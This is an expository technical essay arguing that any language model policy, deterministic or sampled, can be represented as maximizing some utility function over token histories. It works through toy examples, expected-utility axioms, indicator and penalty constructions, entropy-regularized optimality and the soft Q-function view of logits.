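# Representing any language model as a utility maximizer over token histories

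## Policies, token histories and utility functions

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. In economics and decision theory, a utility maximizer is anything that always picks the option that scores highest on some fixed scale of better and worse. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as maximizers of expected utility (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). This raises the question of whether today's chat models already do.

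Whether a language model counts as a utility maximizer depends on what the utility function assigns values to. If it can assign values to exact token histories, then every possible model, including one that writes nonsense, maximizes some utility function.

### Tokens, histories and the policy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens are usually chosen by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates with the string abcababc. The most common pair of adjacent symbols is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, applied to a large amount of internet text, turns an alphabet of around a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand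 tokens. Several paragraphs of English then become a sequence on the order of a hundred tokens. A special token, written END here, marks the end of a text.

A history is the sequence of tokens so far in a conversation, from the prompt to the latest token. A completed history is a transcript. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token for every history. It is like a table with a row for each history and a column for each token, where each row adds up to 1. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) first define a language model informally as a collection of next-symbol distributions, one for each string so far, which amounts to this table.

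The table for a real model is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens yields 10^400 different sequences of length one hundred. A neural network instead computes any single row on demand. Most of what follows doesn't depend on how the network works, and two systems with the same table have the same policy even if their internals are quite different.

A toy model keeps the table small enough to look at. Its vocabulary is Yes, No, very and END, and its prompt is always the same yes-or-no question, so there is no need to write the prompt out each time. The deterministic version of the model writes "Yes" and then END. The sampled version writes "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2, and then END. Here are the first few rows for the sampled version:

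| History after the prompt | Yes | No | very | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The deterministic version has 1, 0, 0, 0 in the first row and is otherwise the same. The toy model never reaches the last two rows by its own choices, but they are still part of the policy because a policy covers every history, including those that could occur only if someone else typed some of the tokens.

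### From the table to text

We generate text by looking up the row for the current history, drawing a token with the probabilities in that row, and adding it to the end. We repeat this with the longer history until END comes up. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes generation as this recursion. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through END, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out. In the sampled toy model, "Yes END" has probability 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, "No END" has probability 0.2, and every other transcript has probability zero.

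Some policies never write END. For example, a policy that writes "very" after every history puts all its probability on an infinite reply. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) excludes such cases by assumption. A more concrete way to exclude them is to cap the length, which makes every conversation end and the set of possible transcripts finite. If the toy model may write at most three tokens, including END, there are 13 possible transcripts: one with END alone, three with one word before END, and nine with two.

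In a real model the probabilities come from scores, or logits, one for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe the common practice, which is to divide each score by a number called the temperature, exponentiate, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

probability of a token = exp(score of the token / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

The temperature T sets how much randomness survives. Take the toy model's 0.8 and 0.2 as the result at T = 1, so that "Yes" is four times as likely as "No". At T = 0.5 the odds get squared, to 16 to 1, and "Yes" comes up about 94% of the time. At T = 2 the odds are only 2 to 1. As T falls towards zero the odds grow without limit and the sampled version turns into the deterministic one. The same network at two temperatures is therefore two policies, and a claim about what "the model" prefers ought to come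 with a temperature. (A small idealization: finite scores never give a probability of exactly zero, so the zeros in the table stand for numbers too small to matter.)

In a chat, the user also writes part of the token history. In the car-dealer task of *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks for training models on longer exchanges, the policy produces the seller's tokens, the environment produces the buyer's, and both go into one shared history. During the model's turn, the next history is the old one with the chosen token appended. After the turn ends, the next history also depends on what the user writes. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, remark that in a conversation of several turns the policy "cannot produce a trajectory alone", and they model the user as a separate probability distribution over next messages, given the conversation so far and the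 model's reply.

The probability of a transcript with several turns thus has some factors from the policy's table and some from the user. The model affects the user's factors only indirectly, by changing the history to which the user responds. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) treats this indirect influence as one of two things that make planning a conversation hard. The other is that the human's reply is random and outside the planner's control.

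### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent has preferences about, with higher numbers for the things it prefers. When each choice leads to a known outcome, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300. The spacing also matters when outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act.

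The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means being dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking the umbrella is better. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

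For a chat model, the acts are tokens. The expected utility of writing a token after a given history is the sum, over all transcripts that could follow, of each transcript's utility times its probability given that history and token. These probabilities account for both the user's possible replies and the tokens the model may sample later. If "Yes END" has utility 1 and every other transcript has utility 0, then in the toy model writing "Yes" has an expected utility of 1 and writing "No" has an expected utility of 0. The deterministic policy therefore has an expected utility of 1, and the sampled policy has 0.8.

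Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, is a standard formula for agents that choose well most of the time but don't always choose the best option. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of the product of its expected utility and a "rationality parameter", which runs from zero (pure chance) to infinity (always the best option). This is the temperature formula with expected utilities in place of scores and the rationality parameter in place of 1/T. The shared formula doesn't establish that a model's scores are its utilities. A score is whatever number yields the right probability for the next token, and inferring any preference from it requires a further argument.

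### What a representation theorem does

So far the utility numbers have come from nowhere. A representation theorem supplies them: it states conditions on an agent's preferences under which some utility function fits those preferences. The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Their agents compare lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem has four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains at length and which come down to the following:

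- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when the same chance of some third lottery C dilutes both.

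An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The encyclopedia's holiday example shows how to derive utilities from preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If the traveller finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

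Not every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle with two choices, in which one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse. The contradiction goes away if we treat "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a different prize from plain "nothing", because the two prizes may then have different utilities. Whether these people violate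 the axioms therefore depends on how finely we describe what they get.

The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences, but it does not imply that the agent stores the function or calculates with it. Philosophers disagree about how much more one may read into the numbers. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes this disagreement for degrees of belief. Constructivists hold that the structure of the preferences explains the numbers, while realists hold that the numbers stand for something psychologically real that helps to cause the preferences. One can take either position on utilities too. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, are among the critics who insist that an agent need not have a utility function just because it can be represented with one. One reason is that the same preferences also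 fit other representations, in which the agent does not maximize expected utility.

Another mistake with language models is to confuse the training objective with a utility function. In a forum thread titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, some participants answered that it does, because the training code contains an objective that rewards predicting the most likely next token. Others replied that this is the training signal. After training, the parameters stay frozen, and the score on that objective no longer affects anything the model does. The second group has the better argument, and I think most decision theorists would agree, at least if "utility function" means what it means in a representation theorem.

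 A function of that kind describes the choices of the finished policy, whatever process produced them.

An observer of a chat model also has less evidence than von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed. Their agent has preferences between all possible lotteries, while a policy shows only which tokens follow which histories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, completeness holds automatically if preference is nothing more than choice and a choice is unavoidable. A model always produces some next token, so its preferences are complete in this sense, but many different utility functions fit such sparse evidence.

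### What the preferences are about

A utility function's preference domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to. The domain differs among the classic theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents have preferences over lotteries, the statistician Leonard Savage's over acts, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's over propositions. Savage's outcomes must be chosen carefully, because each must be worth the same whatever the state of the world. "I have a bathing suit" fails this requirement, since a bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" comes closer, and one can keep adding such detail indefinitely.

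A chat model's utility function could be defined over at least three sets of objects. The most fine-grained is the set of whole transcripts. In the toy model, which has a cap of three tokens, this set has 13 members. "Yes END" and "very Yes END" are as distinct as any other two members, and each can have any utility.

A coarser domain consists of answers. "Yes END" and "very Yes END" plausibly give the same answer to the question, so a utility function over answers must assign them the same number. Using this domain requires choosing a rule for which transcripts count as the same answer, called an outcome map.

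The third candidate is states of the world. Suppose the question in the toy model is whether a shop is open. The user reads the reply and either goes or stays home, and a utility function might depend only on which of these happens. Jiang and colleagues study a practical case of this kind, where the reward comes only when a conversation ends in an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved support issue. Many different conversations can end in the same purchase. The user's moves, which the model doesn't control, matter most here because the model's tokens affect the outcome only through what the user does next.

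Saying that a chat model maximizes a utility function doesn't specify which of these domains the function has. It might assign utility to what happens to shops and customers, or to the exact placement of the word "very".

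## The proof for a model that always picks the same next token

Every deterministic model, such as a chat model run at temperature zero with a fixed rule for breaking ties, maximizes some utility function over transcripts. Anyone who has a table of the model's choices can write the function down. The proof takes a few lines, but one well-known version fails when the model can affect how long the conversation lasts.

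### The same utility for every transcript

The easiest way to make a policy optimal is to give every transcript the same utility, say 0. Every policy then has an expected utility of 0, so all of them are optimal, because a maximizer only has to pick an option that does at least as well as every other.

This case is a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is optimizing. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent tries to make the total large. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. To choose among the candidates, Ng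 and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin, and they added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states.

In the toy model, the constant function gives all 256 deterministic policies the same score. With a cap of three tokens, the model has a free choice after four histories: nothing yet, "Yes", "No" and "very". After two words, only END fits under the cap. Each free choice is among four tokens, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 policies. A more informative function would score the model's own policy above most of the others.

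### One point for a transcript without deviations

Each of the model's tokens in a transcript is a match if it is the token the policy would pick after the history that precedes it, and a deviation otherwise. The user's tokens count as neither. The indicator utility of the transcript is 1 if all the model's tokens are matches and 0 if there is at least one deviation.

If the model follows its policy, every token it writes is the one the policy picks, so the transcript contains no deviations and scores 1, whatever the user writes. No transcript scores more than 1, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility.

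Now suppose a rival policy first picks a different token from the original policy after a history that the original reaches with probability p > 0. The two policies pick the same tokens up to that point, so the rival also reaches this history with probability p. Every transcript that continues from the rival's deviation scores 0, so the rival's expected utility is at most 1 − p, which is less than 1. If the rival is a sampled model that deviates there only with probability q > 0, its expected utility is at most 1 − pq, which is also less than 1.

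For example, suppose the model tells users that a shop is open, and 30% of them ask whether it is sure. The original policy answers "Yes", while an otherwise identical rival answers "No". The original policy gets 1 and the rival gets 0.7. If no user ever asks, both get 1, because the only history where their answers differ never occurs. So whether a history is reachable depends on the user as well as the model.

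The probabilities of the user's messages affect how much a rival policy loses, but not which policy is best. In the umbrella example, the best choice depended on the probability of rain. Here the policy gets its full point with any user, even a hostile one who has studied the table and picks every message to make the model fail. The proof therefore doesn't require the model to predict anything about the user or to have any beliefs.

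Of the 256 policies for the toy model, the indicator gives 1 to the 16 that write "Yes" and then END, and 0 to the other 240. The 16 differ only in what they would write after "No" or "very".

### One point for every matching token

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used a slightly different utility function to argue that maximizing expected utility does not make a system goal-directed. Katja Grace (2021) restated the argument with the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes utility if its utility function returns 1 for whatever it actually does.

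Shah's function scores each step separately:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Each action is a token, and a transcript's utility is the number of the model's tokens that match the policy's choice. If every conversation contains exactly n of the model's tokens, the policy gets the maximum utility, n, and another policy loses 1 for each token on which it deviates.

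But a chat model can usually decide when to stop. We can see why this matters by raising the toy model's cap to four tokens and adding two rows to its table. The policy now writes "very" after "Yes very" and END after "Yes very very". Starting from the prompt, it still writes "Yes" and then END, which gives two matches and a score of 2.

If we change a single row so that the model writes "very" after "Yes" instead of stopping, it produces "Yes very very END". It gets 1 for "Yes" and 0 for the first "very", which is a deviation. The second "very" is what the original policy would have written after "Yes very", so it scores 1, and so does END, for a total of 3. The original policy therefore fails to maximize the utility function built to fit it, because a deviation that prolongs the conversation can gain more points than it loses.

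Shah cited an earlier paper for the construction, and one of that paper's authors replied that an agent might depart from the policy to keep the interaction from ending and collect more utility later. Shah answered that he had assumed an infinite horizon, meaning that the interaction never ends. The proof works under that assumption, at least if later steps count for less, so that total utility stays finite. All policies then go through the same steps, so none can gain utility by adding more.

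When conversations end, counting later steps for less does not always make the policy optimal. Suppose each step counts for a fraction g of the one before. "Yes END" is worth 1 + g, while "Yes very very END" is worth 1 + g² + g³, so the longer transcript is worth more if g is above roughly 0.62. If g is below one half, the policy is always optimal, because a deviation loses more than all later steps together could make up for.

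In the extreme case, only the next step's reward counts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the same numbers as Shah in this setting, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on how to infer what people want when they may plan badly. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Their greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so it reproduces a policy exactly when the reward is 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for any other. The stopping problem doesn't arise because this planner would never give up a point now for two points later. The result also covers token histories, since Armstrong and Mindermann allow a state to contain everything that has happened so far. However, a greedy planner does not in general maximize total utility,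 so the result doesn't show that the policy maximizes the sum.

### Penalties instead of points

Scoring each match as 0 and each deviation as −1 fixes the sum. The utility of a transcript is then minus the number of deviations in it. In the example, "Yes END" has no deviations and scores 0, while "Yes very very END" has one and scores −1, so stopping is now the better choice.

In the general case, the policy scores 0 from any history onward if it keeps picking its own tokens, whatever the user does. Any other token scores −1 immediately, and later tokens can add at most 0, so the policy's token is strictly better than every alternative. The argument holds for conversations of any length, including when a policy writes "very" forever and never reaches END. That policy never deviates, so its score stays at 0, whereas under Shah's sum it would grow without limit.

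Here are the scores of four transcripts under each utility function, for the toy model with a cap of four tokens:

| Transcript | Constant | Indicator | Sum of matches | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes END | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| very END | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| very Yes END | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Yes very very END | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The penalty version is Shah's version with 1 subtracted at every step. This can change which behaviour is optimal, because the model can choose when to stop and longer outputs lose more. The subtraction lowers the total for "Yes END" from 2 to 0 and the total for "Yes very very END" from 3 to −1. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the standard result that adding a constant to a reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but that result requires every policy to take the same number of steps, or the interaction to go on for ever with later steps counting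 for less.

One could also keep the points as they are and add one point for each unused step under the cap. "Yes END" then gets 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 3 for the longer transcript. Every score is 4 higher than the penalty score, so the ranking is the same.

The author who raised the stopping problem proposed a different fix, in which the agent earns no points after its first deviation. "Yes very very END" then scores only 1, for its opening "Yes". In general, a rival stops earning points once it departs from the policy, while the policy earns at least one more, for the token the rival got wrong.

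### What the proof leaves undetermined

The policy is optimal under both the indicator and the penalties, but the two differ on histories that the policy would never produce. Suppose that someone else writes "very" at the start of the toy model's reply and leaves the model to continue, as can happen with real chat models when software supplies the opening words of an answer. The transcript already contains a deviation, so its indicator utility is 0 whatever comes next. The policy chooses END after "very", but every other continuation is equally good under the indicator. The same is true under the repair that freezes the score after the first deviation.

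Under the penalties, END is strictly best after "very" too, because one deviation has already lowered the score by a point and another would lower it by a second point. With the cap back at three tokens, 16 of the 256 policies tie for the best score from the prompt, under both the indicator and the penalties. Of these 16, only the original policy also makes the best choice under the penalties after every other history.

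This matters when someone tries to infer a model's policy from its conversations. Ordinary conversations never show what the model would do after words it would not have written itself. Two models can therefore behave identically in every ordinary conversation and still have different tables, and an observer who sees only those conversations can't tell which table to use to build the utility function.

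Conversely, many utility functions fit the same policy. The toy model with a cap of three has 13 possible transcripts and always produces "Yes END". Any utility function that ranks "Yes END" highest makes this behaviour optimal, regardless of how it orders the other 12 transcripts. There are 479,001,600 such orders, not counting ties, and "No END" can rank anywhere from second to last.

Even the entire table doesn't determine a unique utility function, because the penalties need not all be −1. With penalties of 0.01 for some deviations and 1,000 for others, the policy still scores 0 and everything else scores less. The table determines which token is best after each history, but not how much worse the others are.

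A transcript's utility can also be divided among its steps in different ways. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* include the standard result on potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies. In a conversation, this amounts to raising the model's score for reaching a certain history and subtracting the same amount at the next step. For example, we could add 5 to the toy model's score for opening with "No" and subtract 5 from its score for whatever token it writes next. "No" then scores 4 at the first step (the added 5 minus the penalty of 1 for a deviation), and "Yes" scores 0. The greedy planner would switch to "No", but a model that maximizes the total would still write "Yes", because "No END" totals −1 once the 5 is subtracted. The scores of single tokens can therefore suggest a strong preference for "No" even though the utility function over finished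 transcripts is unchanged.

All of this assumes that the model maximizes something. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without this assumption, even the sign of the rewards can be reversed. If all the rewards are multiplied by −1, a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward produces the same policy.

### Where the construction comes from

In the paper Shah cited, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose to align AI systems by training one model to predict what users approve of and using its predictions as the reward for another. To argue that a suitable reward function exists, they let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They claim that if H is not empty, there is a reward function of this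 kind whose optimal policies all stay within H.

This argument concerns aligned behaviour, but it extends to any behaviour, as Shah's does, if H is the set of histories in which the model has never deviated from a given policy. With a check at every step, this gives the repaired version, in which the model earns no further points once it deviates. This choice of H also removes a weakness in the original argument, which is that a non-empty H can be impossible to stay in if the environment can push the agent out. The user can't push the model out of this H, because nothing the user writes counts as a deviation.

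Leike and colleagues did not think the existence of a reward function solves the practical problem. They also asked whether a reward model could represent that function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

The indicator function appeared earlier, in almost the same form as above, in a draft of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011). Dewey was studying agents that maximize a utility function over their interaction history, which he called O-maximizers. He hoped to show that they all share some characteristic pattern of behaviour, but concluded that this is impossible because any agent can be rewritten as an O-maximizer. The utility function is 1 if every one of the agent's actions in the history is the one it would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The draft was probably circulating by 25 April 2011, when Tyler (2011) posted a link to the paper in an online newsgroup. A later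 version seems to omit the passage.

One critic of Dewey's construction compared it to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. One has to run the original policy to know which token earns the point, so the utility function plays no part in producing the choice. A defender replied that the resulting agent still assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the one with the highest, which is all the definition requires. The critic is right that the utilities come from the policy, but the proof needs only a function under which the policy's choices are the best available, and the indicator function meets that requirement.

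## The proof for a model that samples its tokens

A model that samples can write different tokens after the same history, so there is no single token we can give it a point for writing. The toy model writes "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2. Under plain expected utility, this is optimal only if both answers are equally good, so the utility function can't explain why "Yes" comes up four times as often. To account for the 0.8, we have to change either what counts as a choice or what counts as optimal.

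### Random choices require ties

Suppose a policy is optimal for some utility function over transcripts. After a history that occurs with probability p, it writes token a with probability q > 0 and sometimes writes token b. If the expected utility of a were lower than that of b by some amount d, another policy could write b whenever the original would have written a. Its expected utility would be higher by p × q × d, so the original would not be optimal. Therefore, all the tokens that an optimal policy may write after a history must have the same expected utility, and no other token can have a higher one.

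This is why the sampled toy model did worse than the deterministic version when only "Yes END" had any utility. The sampled model is optimal only if "Yes END" and "No END" have the same utility and no other transcript has more. But then an even split is also optimal, and so is always writing "No". In general, if a sampled policy is optimal, so is any deterministic policy that always picks one of the tokens the sampled policy might have written. So no utility function over transcripts makes a sampled policy the only optimal one.

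The other 11 transcripts can have lower utilities in the toy model because its table contains zeros. In a real network, every token has a positive probability, so the policy can be optimal only if all completions of a prompt have the same utility. For a given prompt, the policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of all possible transcripts, with positive weights. A deterministic policy could write the best transcript every time, so an optimal policy's average must equal the highest utility. This is possible only if all the utilities are equal. If the toy model's zeros stand for tiny positive numbers, "very very END" must be exactly as good as "Yes END". Utilities may still differ between prompts, because the model doesn't choose its prompt.

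Some samplers discard unlikely tokens, which again gives some transcripts zero probability. For example, Rafailov and colleagues generated some of their summaries by drawing from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. A utility function can then rank the excluded transcripts below the others, but the remaining transcripts must still have equal utility.

With a user in the conversation, the utility function need not be constant, but the model's choice of tokens must not affect expected utility. Suppose the user replies "thanks" 90% of the time after "Yes" and 50% of the time after "No". If "thanks" is worth 1 and anything else 0, "Yes" is better, so the sampled policy isn't optimal. If we raise the value of "thanks" after "No" to 1.8, both answers have an expected utility of 0.9 and the sampled policy is optimal.

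This balance fails as soon as the user's habits change, whereas the proof for deterministic models works with any user. If a model gives every token a positive probability and must be optimal with any user, its utility function must assign the same utility to all transcripts that share a prompt. When two such transcripts differ in the model's first token, some possible user would respond so that either could occur, depending on what the model writes, and the two must therefore have equal utility. Two transcripts with the same first token must also have equal utility, because each has the same utility as any third transcript with a different first token.

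### Treating the random numbers as part of the history

A computer running a sampled model normally draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed series of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The toy model could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "Yes" if it is below 0.8 and "No" otherwise. Once we know the number, the model is deterministic. If we include the number in the history, the indicator utility works as before, and gives the point to "Yes" when the number is below 0.8 and to "No" when it is not.

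The utility function must use the same random number as the model. If it used a separate draw, the sampled model would match the token it favors with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a model that always wrote "Yes" would match it with probability 0.8. This method therefore enlarges the preference domain from transcripts to transcripts paired with random numbers. Two conversations with the same words can have different utilities because the generator produced different numbers.

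The Gumbel-max trick puts the randomness into the utilities instead. For each token, we draw a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compute

g = −log(−log u)

We add g to the logarithm of the token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. (All logarithms here are natural.) This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability that the policy gives it.

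The quantity −log u has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, on average once per unit of time. Dividing it by a token's probability gives the waiting time for an alarm whose rate equals that probability. The token with the highest total is the one for which this quotient is lowest, so it is the token whose alarm goes off first. In the example, the alarm for "Yes" has a rate of 0.8 and the alarm for "No" has a rate of 0.2. The chance that an alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is 1 here, so "Yes" has the highest total with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2.

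In the toy model, "Yes" starts with log 0.8 = −0.223 and "No" with log 0.2 = −1.609, a difference of 1.386. Adding the random terms gives "No" the higher total exactly 20% of the time.

The trick also works for whole replies if we add one random term to the log-probability of each transcript. The sampled model then behaves like a population of deterministic maximizers, 80% of which rank "Yes END" first. Economists use such random utility models to describe buyers whose tastes they can't fully observe. This accounts for the 0.8 probability, but the utility function changes with every draw, so the model doesn't maximize any single function throughout.

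### A bonus for randomness

We can keep a single utility function if we change the objective to also reward randomness. We measure the randomness of a choice by its entropy, which is the average of −log probability. A choice with only one possible outcome has entropy 0, the 0.8/0.2 choice has 0.500, and an even split between two tokens has 0.693. A policy is soft-optimal if it maximizes expected utility plus β times the entropy of its token choices, where β > 0 sets the weight on randomness.

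Let π(a | h) be the probability that the policy writes token a after history h. We define the reward for each of the model's tokens as

r(h, a) = β log π(a | h)

and the utility of a transcript as the sum of these rewards. For a single reply, this is β times the log-probability of the whole reply.

The policy π is then soft-optimal. To prove this, consider a rival policy π′. After any history h, its expected reward plus its entropy bonus for the next token is

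β × the sum over tokens of π′(a | h) × log(π(a | h) / π′(a | h))

The logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Replacing each logarithm with this bound shows that the sum is at most 0, and that it equals 0 only if the two policies have the same row for this history. A rival therefore scores at most 0 at every step, whatever the user writes, while π always scores 0. Any rival that differs from π after a history it can reach does strictly worse.

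Here are the scores of four policies for the toy model's first token, with β = 1:

| Probability of "Yes" | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| 0 | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |

The policy that always writes "Yes" has the highest expected reward. The sampled model scores higher overall only because of the bonus, so it doesn't maximize expected utility in the ordinary sense.

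No utility function over the two answers could produce this ranking, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between the utilities of its parts, and the 0.8/0.2 mixture scores higher than always giving either answer. The ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. "Yes" ranks above "No", so the axiom requires that order to hold when each is mixed with an 80% chance of "Yes". But the first then becomes a certain "Yes", which scores −0.223, and the second becomes the 0.8/0.2 mixture, which scores 0. Soft-optimality is therefore a different standard from expected utility maximization, and this proof doesn't show that a sampled model maximizes expected utility.

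The bonus must also leave out the user's randomness. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the entropy of a whole interaction is the entropy from the policy's choices plus the entropy from the environment's responses. If the bonus covered both, a policy could gain by provoking unpredictable replies. Suppose the user always says the same thing after "Yes" but chooses between two replies with equal probability after "No". "No" would then get an extra bonus of 0.693, and the best policy would write "Yes" with probability 2/3 instead of 0.8. When the bonus covers only the model's tokens, the user's probabilities cancel when policies are compared.

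Tokens with zero probability need a reward of minus infinity, since the logarithm of zero is not finite. Blondel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every reply up to a maximum length has a positive probability. With finite rewards, a soft-optimal policy gives every token a positive probability, so a deterministic model is never exactly soft-optimal. It is only the limit as β falls to zero, and it needs a separate proof using ordinary expected utility.

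### Why a language model is always a soft Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues arrived at a similar result starting from the network's scores. They treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Here the state is the history, the action is the next token, and the next state is the history with that token appended. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already described models of this type as policies whose actions are symbols and whose states are the text so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses a version that gives the whole reward at the final END and counts later steps as much as earlier ones.

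This process is simpler than most because a history gets longer with every token and so never recurs. Another advantage, as *ShiQ* (2025) points out, is that a history already shows how many steps are left. The best action usually depends on this when a task has a limited number of steps.

Two functions describe what the future is worth. The soft value V(h) is the highest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses available from history h onward. The soft Q-function, Q(h, a), is the expected total if the model writes a next and then continues in the best way. For a single reply, the soft Bellman equation connects them:

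Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + V(h + a)

Here h + a is the history with a appended, and V is 0 once the transcript has ended. Without an entropy bonus, V(h) would be the highest Q(h, a) for any token. With the bonus, it is a smoothed version of this maximum:

V(h) = β log(the sum of exp(Q(h, a) / β) over all tokens)

The soft-optimal policy writes a with probability exp((Q(h, a) − V(h)) / β).

Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Given any Q-function, we can compute V from the formula above and then the reward, r(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h + a). To show that different rewards can't share a Q-function, suppose that two do. We work backwards from the ends of the transcripts to the first token where the two rewards differ. All the later rewards agree, so V(h + a) is the same under both, and the Bellman equation then gives two different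 values of Q(h, a), which contradicts the assumption.

The proof can work backwards from the end because histories never recur. Blondel and colleagues explain that, for processes with loops, the standard condition for a unique Q-function is that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This condition is unnecessary for token histories.

If we take the network's scores as Q and the temperature as β, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is the same as the formula for the soft-optimal policy. By the lemma, some reward function has these scores as its optimal Q-function. Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model is "always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function", though they add that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) restates the result as a proposition and uses it to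 train models on steps of reasoning instead of single tokens.

For example, suppose the toy model's network gives "Yes" a score of 1.386 and "No" a score of 0 as the first token, which yields 0.8 and 0.2 at β = 1. Suppose END has a score of 3 after "Yes" and 0 after "No", and all the other scores are so low that we can ignore them. The subtraction gives these rewards:

| Token | Score (Q) | Value of the next history (V) | Reward |
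|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" as first token | 1.386 | 3 | −1.614 |
| END after "Yes" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "No" as first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| END after "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

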